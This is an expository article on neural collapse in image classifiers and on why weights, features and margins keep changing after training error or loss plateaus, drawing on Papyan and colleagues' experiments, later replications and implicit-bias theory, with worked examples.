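# Neural collapse and continued change after training plateaus

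## What it means for training to plateau or converge

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to move the network's outputs closer to known right answers, and a number called the loss measures how far off the outputs still are. The loss usually drops steeply during training and then levels out. A plateau is a stretch of training in which a named quantity, such as the loss, stays within a stated tolerance. A network has converged when further steps would change nothing, which is often not true of a network at a plateau. The weights can keep changing for as long as training runs, and someone who measures only the loss may not notice.

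Much of the evidence comes from classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) divides a classifier into two parts. All the layers except the last turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), called the features. The last layer, a linear readout, multiplies the features by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b, one for each class. The result, Wh(x) + b, contains one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights to one set of examples, the training data, and test the network on a separate set, the held-out data, which they don't use for fitting. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

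### Why accuracy stops before the loss does

Accuracy is a poor training objective because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no answers, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers therefore usually train classifiers on cross-entropy. A standard formula converts the classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss on each example is −ln q, where q is the probability assigned to the correct class. The main alternative is the squared loss, which is the squared difference between the output and a target number.

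Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.3 for fox. Its answer is narrowly right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the probability of "cat" rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.105, and at 0.999 it is 0.001. Accuracy on this photograph is 100% in all three cases. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that a classifier with every training answer right can have any cross-entropy between zero and ln p, where p is the number of classes and ln p is the loss of a uniform guess. For ten classes, ln p is about 2.3. A low enough loss, however, guarantees that the answers are right. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, can use a total training loss below ln 2, about 0.69, as proof that every training answer is right, because the correct class must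 then have a probability above one half on every example.

The terminal phase of training begins when the error first reaches almost zero. Papyan and colleagues found that the features settle into a symmetric arrangement, called neural collapse, during this phase. Training can still increase the margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^−m), so a margin of 6.9 gives a loss of 0.001 and a margin of 13.8 gives 0.000001. Doubling every number in the readout doubles the margin, which is enough to produce this thousandfold drop in loss without changing any of the network's answers.

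A fall in loss from 0.001 to 0.000001 is invisible on a plot with a linear axis. If the chart is 20 centimetres tall and its axis runs from 0 to 2.3, the fall covers less than a tenth of a millimetre, which is within the thickness of the printed line. On a logarithmic axis, it takes up as much room as the fall from 1 to 0.001. Whether the loss has plateaued therefore depends on the tolerance. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use a relative tolerance. They divide the largest loss in a window by the smallest, subtract 1, and call the window a 10% plateau if the result is below 0.1. The fall from 0.001 to 0.000001 scores 999 on that measure, but it would count as a plateau under an absolute tolerance of 0.01.

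Real networks can keep changing after their training error reaches zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training error was 0% at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between those epochs, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, and the length of the last layer's weight vector grew from 25.9 to 27.54. Held-out error hardly moved, going from 8.92% to 8.9%, but held-out cross-entropy worsened from 1.01 to 1.18 because larger weights made the network more confident in its remaining wrong answers. Whether training seemed to have plateaued therefore depended on which measure was tracked.

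### What moves the weights

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the change in the loss for a small change in that weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way down its slope, and the learning rate η sets how far. Computing the slopes on all the training data at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates them from a small random batch, 128 images in most of Papyan and colleagues' runs. The difference between the estimate and the full gradient is called gradient noise.

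The learning rate normally follows a schedule. Papyan and colleagues divided theirs by ten a third of the way through most runs and again at two thirds. Language models more often get a warmup, in which the rate climbs to its peak, and then a long decline along a cosine curve, as Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, describes. Apte also sets out weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step:

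w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here u is the optimiser's update and λ is the strength of the decay. For plain SGD, this decay is the same as adding a penalty of λ‖w‖²/2 to the loss, but the two differ for optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

Modern networks also tend to be overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 3. Any two weights that sum to 3 fit the example perfectly, so the set of perfect solutions, called the zero-loss set, is a line. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version for the squared loss and smooth networks. With n weights and d data points, the perfect solutions, if any exist, generically form a surface of n − d dimensions. At such a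 solution, a network with a million weights and 50,000 single-number targets would have 950,000 directions in which a small step leaves the loss unchanged to leading order. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, offered early evidence that networks make large movements through such flat regions after their loss settles.

Movement along the zero-loss set doesn't change the training loss, but it can change the model's output on other inputs. If the two-weight model starts at (−5, 8) and is trained by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, its output on the training example stays within 0.002 of the target throughout. The decay halves the gap between the two weights about every 7,000 steps until they are near (1.5, 1.5), which raises the output on the unseen input (1, 0) from −5 to 1.5. In a model whose output is w₁w₂x, by contrast,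 moving the weights from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) leaves the output unchanged on every input. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described networks trained on small algorithmic tasks whose held-out accuracy rose long after they had fitted their training data. This effect, known as grokking, must involve movement that changes the function.

Parameter drift is continued net movement of the weights after a plateau begins. It can have several causes. The loss may still be falling by amounts too small to see. Weight decay, or another pressure besides fitting the data, may keep changing the weights after the data are fitted. Gradient noise may also keep moving them. In directions that do not affect the loss, no loss gradient opposes the movement, so small changes add up instead of cancelling.

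### Six things that can converge

The statement that a network "has converged" can refer to the loss, the gradient, the weights, the direction of the weights regardless of their length, the network's predictions, or the probability distribution from which the weights are in effect drawn at each step. Models small enough to solve by hand show that some of these can converge while others do not.

| Model | Loss | Gradient of the loss | Weights | Direction | Predictions | Distribution |
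|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with one weight, no decay | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Grow without limit | Fixed | Settle | None: the weight runs off to infinity |
| One weight with weight decay | Settles above its minimum | Settles away from 0 | Settle | Settles | Settle | A single point |
| One weight with gradient noise | Average settles | Keeps jumping | Keep jumping | Keeps flipping | Keep jumping | Settles |
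| Two weights drifting on the zero-loss line | Flat near 0 | Near 0 | Still moving | Still turning | Flat on training data, changing elsewhere | Not yet settled |

In the classifier with one weight, the weight w is itself the margin and the loss is ln(1 + e^−w). With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent makes w grow roughly as ln t after t steps. After a thousand steps w is about 6.9, and after a million it is about 13.8, which are the two margins worked out above. The loss and the gradient both approach zero, but w never stops growing because no finite weight gives zero loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that linear classifiers behave this way whenever a flat boundary can separate the classes. The weight vector is ŵ ln t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, where ŵ points in the direction with the largest margin. Its length grows without bound, but its direction converges, with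 an error that usually shrinks only as 1/ln t. The squared loss has finite minimisers, so the weights can converge under it. In general, even the direction need not converge. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth function, modelled on the shape of a Mexican hat, on which the direction circles forever.

Weight decay produces the reverse, where the weights stop changing even though the slope of the loss is not zero. In Apte's example, the loss is a(w − c)²/2, and gradient descent with decay ends at w = ac/(a + λ) instead of at the minimum c. With a = c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight stops at 0.909, where the slope is −0.09 and the decay cancels it. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the training objective is zero, so this point is stationary if the objective includes the decay penalty, but not if it is the loss alone. Interpreting a measured gradient therefore requires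 knowing which of the two objectives it was computed from.

The size of the gradient can even grow late in training. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, saw it more than double towards the end of a run on a language model with 120 million weights. This happens because, in layers whose outputs the network rescales to a standard size, weight decay pushes the ratio of gradient length to weight length towards √(2λ/η), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and η is the learning rate. As the schedule lowers η, this target rises, so a hundredfold cut in η raises it tenfold. The actual ratio follows the target upward with a lag.

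Gradient noise gives the clearest case of a distribution that converges while the weights do not. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work through a single weight x with loss dx²/2. Each step of SGD shrinks x by the factor 1 − ηd and adds fresh noise of size ησ, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Shrinkage and noise come into balance when the variance of x reaches

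ησ² / (d(2 − ηd)).

With d = σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the weight scatters around the minimum with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the loss averages 0.026 above its lowest value. More training at that rate won't lower the average. Cutting η to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 and the average excess loss to 0.0025. The bell curve that describes the scatter is a stationary distribution, meaning that further steps leave it unchanged even though the weight x keeps moving. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, proved that on strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, SGD with a constant rate approaches the same stationary distribution from any starting point. Deep networks have no such guarantee. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not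 converge* (2022), two starting points may lead to different long-run averages.

Parameters can keep moving even without randomness in training. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran exact gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. The parameters settled at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.04 they kept jumping among a few points indefinitely. The loss and gradient jumped too, and only their averages over time settled.

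Training can make progress while the loss sits on a floor of this kind. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, studied schedules that hold the learning rate constant for a long time and then lower it quickly. The loss stays high while the rate is constant and falls sharply when the rate drops. Wen conjectures that the loss landscape resembles a river valley, in which the weights bounce between the slopes while also moving downstream, and that the smaller steps at the end only reveal progress the weights have already made. Similarly, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports that, under an optimiser with steps of fixed size, the loss stays on a floor for thousands of steps while the features turn towards the directions that matter for the task.

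A classifier's accuracy can stay constant while its individual predictions change. It might get ten images in a hundred wrong at one point in training and a different ten wrong later. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings of stable accuracy with large variation on individual images. A network's internal features can also keep changing after its behaviour has settled, or at least not be determined by that behaviour. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared small networks that recognised handwritten digits equally well after different training histories, and their internal features still differed after 50,000 further updates. The experiment matched behaviour mainly by accuracy, so subtler differences in the outputs may have remained.

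For every case of change on a plateau, we therefore need to ask what was flat and within what tolerance, what was still changing, what caused that change, and whether it affected the network's behaviour.

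## Neural collapse in 480 image classifiers

Papyan and colleagues tracked how image classifiers arranged their features during training, which continued well after the classifiers stopped making mistakes on their training data. They used seven standard collections of labelled images. MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10 and STL10 (each with animals and vehicles) have ten classes each, CIFAR100 has 100, and ImageNet has 1,000. The researchers cut MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600, so that every class within a collection had the same number of training images. They left out data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping images, so a network saw the same images in every epoch.

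The researchers trained three families of network on each collection. VGG networks stack their layers in a plain sequence, ResNets add the input of each block of layers to its output, and DenseNets pass each layer the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. Harder collections were paired with deeper networks, for example ResNet152 for ImageNet but ResNet18 for MNIST. The researchers trained 480 models in total because they searched over learning rates. They tried 25 rates between 0.0001 and 0.25 for each of the 18 pairings of a smaller collection with a network family, which makes 450 models, and ten rates for each of the three ImageNet pairings. For every pairing, they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch, so the published curves describe 21 networks.

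All the models were trained to minimise cross-entropy using SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. The weight decay was 0.0001 for ImageNet and 0.0005 for the other datasets. ImageNet runs lasted 300 epochs, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 150 and 225. The other runs lasted 350 epochs, with cuts at about epochs 117 and 233.

Papyan and colleagues mark the start of the terminal phase on their curves at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. They did not require 100% because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images, which can prevent a network from ever fitting every training image. At these thresholds, a CIFAR10 network may still misclassify 50 of its 50,000 training images, and an ImageNet network 2,400 of its 600,000.

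### Class means, spread and the four measures

Let h be the features of one training image. The class mean μ_c is the average of h over all the training images in class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all classes. Two matrices describe how the features vary:

Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W = average over images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

The between-class covariance Σ_B describes how far apart the class means are and in which directions. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how the features of images in a class scatter around their class mean. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. So tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance from an image's features to its class mean, and tr(Σ_B) is the average squared distance from a class mean to the global mean.

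Neural collapse has four parts. In the table, C is the number of classes, M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means μ_c − μ_G, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector or matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). W and b are the weights and constants of the linear readout, and w_c is the row of W for class c.

| Part | What holds in the limit | What the researchers plotted |
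|---|---|---|
| NC1: vanishing within-class spread | Σ_W = 0 | tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C |
| NC2: equal spacing of class means | Centred means have equal lengths, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C−1) | Standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average; standard deviation of the cosines; average distance of the cosines from −1/(C−1) |
| NC3: match between means and classifier weights | Wᵀ/‖W‖ = M/‖M‖ | Squared length of the difference between the two sides |
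| NC4: nearest-class-mean decisions | The class with the highest score w_c·h + b_c is the class whose mean is nearest to h | Share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

In the NC1 measure, Σ_B† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B. It inverts Σ_B in the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all other directions. Multiplying by it expresses the scatter within classes relative to the distances between class means, so doubling every feature leaves the measure unchanged.

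The value −1/(C−1) in NC2 comes from a short calculation. Centred class means always add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine k, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)k, and setting this to zero gives k = −1/(C−1). No set of C vectors can have a lower cosine between every pair, so this is the widest equal spacing possible. The arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its vectors point in opposite directions for two classes, to the corners of an equilateral triangle for three, and to the corners of a regular tetrahedron for four. One explicit version, up to rotation and rescaling, consists of the columns of

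√(C/(C−1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/C),

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

The ideal angle shrinks towards a right angle as classes are added, from 96.4 degrees for ten classes to 90.06 degrees for a thousand. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly at right angles. In the 2,048 feature dimensions of ResNet152, the cosines between them are typically within about 0.02 of zero. A small deviation from the ideal angle is therefore weaker evidence of special structure on ImageNet than on CIFAR10.

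### Three classes in the plane

Suppose a network has two features and three classes, with class means at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The means have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so every cosine is −1/2, which is −1/(C−1) for C = 3. NC2 holds exactly. The global mean is zero, and averaging the three matrices μ_cμ_cᵀ gives Σ_B = I/2. Let the images of each class scatter around their mean with standard deviation s in each coordinate, so that Σ_W = s²I. The inverse of Σ_B is 2I, and therefore

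tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C = tr(2s²I)/3 = 4s²/3.

When s falls from 0.3 to 0.03, NC1 falls a hundredfold, from 0.12 to 0.0012. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest mean rises by less than half a percentage point. It is already right on about 99.6% of images at s = 0.3, because the boundary with each neighbouring class is 2.9 standard deviations away. At s = 0.03 the boundary is 29 standard deviations away and errors have disappeared.

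If the images in the example also varied in a third feature unrelated to class, the measure would stay at 0.12 however large that variation was, because the pseudo-inverse excludes that direction. The plotted quantity can therefore reach zero while Σ_W does not. The measure also grows with the number of classes. For C equally spaced class means of length 1 and the same spread s in every direction the means span, it is (C−1)²s²/C. A spread of 0.03 gives 0.0012 with three classes but 0.90 with a thousand, because an image can differ from its class mean in 999 directions instead of two.

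NC1 does not measure the angles between class means. If the three means were at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, a small enough spread within classes would still make NC1 close to zero. *CÆNL* (2026) points out that ratios of within-class to between-class scatter in general cannot confirm equal angles, a match with the classifier's weights, or nearest-mean decisions. Researchers therefore need to measure all four parts of neural collapse separately.

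### Why the other two parts follow from NC1 and NC2

NC1 and NC2 concern only the features, while NC3 and NC4 also involve the readout. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the readout is the best one for the features it receives.

For the squared loss, they started from a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe, which gives the best readout for fixed features as W = MᵀΣ_T†/C, where Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B is the total covariance. Under NC1, Σ_W is zero, so Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is MMᵀ/C. Substituting this gives

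W = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)†.

Under NC2, MMᵀ stretches every direction spanned by the class means by the same factor, so its pseudo-inverse only rescales those directions, and W is proportional to Mᵀ, which is NC3. In the three-class example, MMᵀ is 3/2 times the identity, so each row of W is two thirds of the corresponding class mean. The best constants b are all 1/3. An image at its own class mean then scores 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for the correct class and −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 for each other class, which are the target values.

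For cross-entropy, the proof applies Soudry and colleagues' largest-margin result to the readout, with the features held fixed. Once every image sits at its class mean, the problem is to find the smallest W that gives each class mean a margin of at least 1. In the example, the solution is again two thirds of the class means, since (2/3)(1 + 1/2) = 1.

NC4 then takes one line. With the features centred, the squared distance from h to a class mean is

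‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·μ_c + ‖μ_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too because the means have equal lengths. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product h·μ_c, which is also the class with the highest score.

The proof assumes fixed features and a fully optimised readout, whereas in a real network the two change together. A follow-up by Han, Papyan and Donoho, which they describe in AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), supports the assumption for the squared loss. They found neural collapse under that loss on three networks and five datasets, and the readout stayed close to the best one for the current features at roughly every point in training. Why the features collapse is a separate question, covered in the next section.

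### What changed after the training error reached zero

All the measures in the table fell as training went on, and Papyan and colleagues report that the collapse continued well into the terminal phase. The extent of the collapse depended on the data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reads the published NC1 curves as reaching about 0.0001 on MNIST but staying above 1 on ImageNet. If the means are equally spaced and the scatter is even, a typical MNIST image is about 1% as far from its class mean as the class mean is from the global mean, while on ImageNet the two distances are about equal. The ImageNet features were therefore still far from collapse, but the networks can still get nearly every training image right because the scatter is divided among 999 directions and only a little of it points towards any one rival class.

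The researchers also tested how robust the networks were to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to alter the network's answer. For each of the 21 networks, they took 100 test images and used a method called DeepFool to look for the smallest such change. They divided its size by the size of the image and averaged the results. From the first epoch with zero training error to the last epoch, this average rose by a median of 0.0252 across the networks, or about 2.5% of the size of the image. The mean rise was 0.2452, nearly ten times as large, so a few networks must have improved far more than the rest. Most of the total gain in robustness came during the terminal phase.

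Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks over the same period, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. The largest gains were for DenseNet on STL10 (67.79% to 70.81%), VGG on ImageNet (47.26% to 50.12%) and VGG on STL10 (65.15% to 68.00%). Some of the other gains were tiny, such as DenseNet's 0.05 points on CIFAR10, which is five of the 10,000 test images.

Accuracy fell in three networks. DenseNet dropped from 77.19% to 76.56% on CIFAR100 and from 65.04% to 62.38% on ImageNet, and ResNet dropped from 65.41% to 64.45% on ImageNet. So two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, got worse in the phase that the paper credits with better generalisation. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so there is no estimate of how much it would vary if training were repeated.

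### What was flat, and what else was changing

Training accuracy plateaued in this experiment, but the loss kept falling throughout the terminal phase, so it is not surprising that the weights and features continued to change. The more informative finding is that networks of very different designs changed towards the same symmetric arrangement. The experiment does not show that features keep reorganising once the loss has levelled out.

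The two cuts in the learning rate make it harder to say what caused the later improvements. The cuts might also have tightened the features around their means by reducing the effect of gradient noise. If a network first reached zero training error before a cut, comparing that epoch with the last one combines the effects of longer training and smaller steps. Separating the two effects would require matching runs at a constant learning rate.

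The choice of learning rates also favours finding a gain in test accuracy. The researchers picked each model for having the lowest test error in the last epoch, which favoured models that were lucky in that epoch but not models that were lucky at the earlier one. If 25 runs were equally good, and chance moved each final accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.2 points without affecting the earlier accuracy, the best run would show a gain of about 0.39 points, slightly more than the median that the researchers reported. The true bias is probably smaller, since the learning rates spanned a factor of 2,500 and many of the runs can't have been close to the best. The three falls in accuracy are more striking because this selection made falls less likely to appear.

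These objections apply much more to test accuracy than to the collapse. NC1 fell by several orders of magnitude, too much to attribute to picking the best of 25 runs, and an explanation based on the schedule would also have to account for the class means becoming equally spaced.

### Later replications

The largest later test covers far more training settings but uses smaller networks. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,888 training runs of a nine-layer ResNet and a nine-layer VGG on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The runs used six optimisers and varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Each lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut one third and two thirds of the way through, as in the 2020 experiments. The analysis covers the approximately 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy.

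The optimiser, and particularly how it applied weight decay, affected whether the full arrangement appeared. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, whereas the related optimiser Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it. The table gives the values for each optimiser's best run, judged by NC3. Lower values mean more collapse, but they can only be compared within a column.

| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
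|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The AdamW run had the tightest classes and the most evenly spaced means of the three, but its readout did not line up with the means. The sum of the rows of W confirms the mismatch. Centred class means add up to zero, so this sum must also be zero if NC2 and NC3 both hold. Zhao and colleagues found that the size of the sum was 0.000015 in the SGD run and 8.09 in the AdamW run, where it had grown during training. The four parts of neural collapse therefore do not always appear together, although the 2020 results had suggested they do. NC4 was the least informative, because it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other three.

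Two of the runs used the same weight decay but different momentum, 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other. Their final training losses were almost identical, but their collapse measures differed considerably. A loss near zero is therefore compatible with more than one arrangement of the features. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which weight decay applies only to the readout. Training can then lower the penalty without changing the scores by shrinking the readout and enlarging the features, and the loss can approach zero without collapse.

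Longer training did not make up for a lack of weight decay. Zhao and colleagues trained the ResNet on FashionMNIST without weight decay, using SGD for 2,000 epochs, although it had fitted every training image by epoch 40. The lowest NC1 they reached was about 0.2. With weight decay, SGD reached about 0.02 in 200 epochs. The measures fell slightly between epochs 200 and 2,000 without weight decay, so the experiment can't rule out that the network would collapse eventually.

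In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) reports a case where cross-entropy training stalled even with weight decay. A five-layer network trained with Adam classified every MNIST training image correctly from epoch 10. Rupa measured NC1 as tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs. In other runs, Rupa switched from cross-entropy to the squared loss after 200 epochs, and the ratio fell below 0.01 around epoch 310. The average length of the feature vectors fell from about 27 early in training to about 1.

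The stall could have come from the learning rate, which declined along a cosine curve and made the late steps small. It could also reflect Rupa's ratio, which counts scatter in directions that the pseudo-inverse ignores, so the measure used in 2020 might have been lower on the same network. The switch to squared loss gave the network a new objective, so the drop that followed was not a continuation of the same training. Still, the network did not reach Rupa's threshold for collapse after 590 epochs of perfect training accuracy.

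Under the squared loss, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 units moved the average time of collapse from epoch 383 to epoch 257. Adding layers had no consistent effect, though the deepest networks Rupa tested took the longest to collapse.

On large datasets with ordinary training methods, the collapse is usually partial. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* measures the ratio of the spread within a class to the length of the class mean, which averaged 0.00075 for a ResNet18 on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet. The paper attributes the difference partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to common practices that the 2020 experiment left out. Data augmentation adds variation within each class, and early stopping ends training before a long terminal phase.

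No network in these experiments reaches exactly zero on NC1, NC2 or NC3, and researchers have not agreed on how small a value must be to count as collapse. Zhao and colleagues judge each value against the same network's value at the start of training and against the lowest value in all their runs, which makes collapse a matter of degree.

### Collapse in regression

A regression network predicts continuous quantities, such as a person's age, instead of choosing from a list of classes. It has no class means, so the four parts of neural collapse don't apply directly. Andriopoulos and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of neural collapse for the last layer of these networks. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) extended it to the layers below.

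Their version treats variation that carries information about the targets as signal, in the role of the differences between class means, and all other variation as noise. For a network that predicts t quantities, a layer has collapsed when four conditions hold:

- Nearly all the variance of its features lies in t directions. The measure is the share of variance left over. If a network predicts two quantities and its features have variances of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 in four perpendicular directions, that share is 0.1.
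- The features in those directions have the same pattern of similarities between examples as the targets do, apart from rotation and scale.
- The weights that act on the features respond mainly to those same directions.
- A linear readout fitted to that layer's features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

Rangamani and Unal trained networks on six real datasets. Three involved copying the actions of simulated robots. The others involved predicting a simulated car's speed and steering, a person's age from a photograph, and the running time of a matrix calculation on a graphics chip. The four conditions tended to appear together, in the last layer and in several layers before it. The running-time data had four targets, but these were repeated measurements of the same calculation, so they were essentially one quantity. The collapsed layers used about one dimension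 for them instead of four.

These measurements compare the layers of trained networks, not successive epochs, so they don't show whether the arrangement formed before or after the loss levelled out. Regression also has no equivalent of the moment when the last training image is classified correctly, so it is harder to say where a terminal phase would begin.

Weight decay also affected collapse. On the driving data, a ResNet18 collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005. With 0.0005 or less, it reached low training and test losses, but its features kept more noise and its weights aligned less closely with those features. In a separate test on synthetic data, too much weight decay produced collapsed layers but worse predictions.

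## Why features and weights keep moving after zero training error

A classifier that labels every training image correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by enlarging its scores. No finite setting of the weights brings the gradient to zero, so much of the movement in the terminal phase is ordinary optimisation. The arrangement that the features move toward is harder to explain, because many arrangements allow the loss to approach zero and only some of them are symmetric.

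### Growth on separable data

The simplest case is logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes trained on cross-entropy. If we flip the sign of every example in the second class, a weight vector w classifies example xᵢ correctly when the margin w·xᵢ is positive. The loss is the sum of ln(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)) over the examples. If w classifies every example correctly, 2w has a lower loss, so no finite w is a minimum.

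Soudry and colleagues make a similar argument about the gradient. Each example pushes w in the direction xᵢ. If a vector v separates the classes, every push has a positive component along v, so the pushes cannot cancel. But gradient descent with a small enough learning rate drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, which can happen here only if w grows without limit.

The one-weight classifier in the first section shows how fast w grows. With very small steps, its weight follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w), and starting from w = 0 this gives

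w + e^w = t + 1.

For large t, w is close to ln t, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand only doubles the weight, from about 6.9 to about 13.8.

With several examples, the direction of w changes too. Once the margins are large, each example's push on w is roughly proportional to e^(−margin). An example whose margin exceeds the smallest one by 5 contributes less than 1% as much as the example with the smallest margin. Late in training, nearly all the movement comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and it increases their margins. The direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

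Consider two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the loss e^(−margin), which is almost identical to cross-entropy at large margins. If the weights start at zero, then at time t they are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The maximum-margin solution is (1, ½), at an angle of 26.6 degrees to the horizontal axis.

| Time t | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | Angle of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 37.8° |
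| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 31.0° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 28.8° |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 14.5 | 27.7° |

The loss is tiny by t = 1,000, but the weight direction is still more than four degrees from its limit. Halving that angle requires roughly squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss falls as 1/t in general, so it shrinks far faster than the error in direction.

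They also proved that if the limiting classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, the held-out loss eventually grows like the logarithm of training time, even though the decision boundary may still be improving. They therefore advise against stopping when the training loss plateaus or the held-out loss rises, and recommend watching the held-out error instead. In their CIFAR-10 network, the length of the last layer's weights grew by an average of about 2.2 per doubling of training time between epochs 50 and 4,000, but by only 0.7 between epochs 200 and 400.

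Whether the weights approach the maximum-margin solution depends on the optimiser. In Soudry and colleagues' small examples, momentum did not change the limit, but weights trained with Adam still pointed in a different direction after two million epochs.

### Margins and directions in deep networks

The main theorems for deep networks assume homogeneity. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Many networks without additive constants have this property if they use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and L is then the number of layers. Since rescaling all the weights this way does not change the predicted classes, researchers use the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the list of all the weights.

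Lyu and Li studied a smoothed version of it, which for the loss e^(−margin) is

ln(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L.

They proved that this quantity never falls once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right. At almost every moment when the weights are changing direction, it is rising. In a network with L layers, the length of the weights grows as (ln t)^(1/L), which is slower in deeper networks because every layer contributes to the growth of the output. Training a three-layer network from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 would lengthen the weights by only about 26%.

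Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and was still rising. When they instead raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to compensate for the shrinking gradient, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Much of the slowness at a constant learning rate therefore comes from the steps shrinking with the gradient.

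Their theorem shows that any direction the weights approach must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the maximum-margin problem. The best solution must meet these first-order conditions, but worse solutions can meet them too, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest possible margin. It also allows the direction to keep moving among several solutions that meet the conditions.

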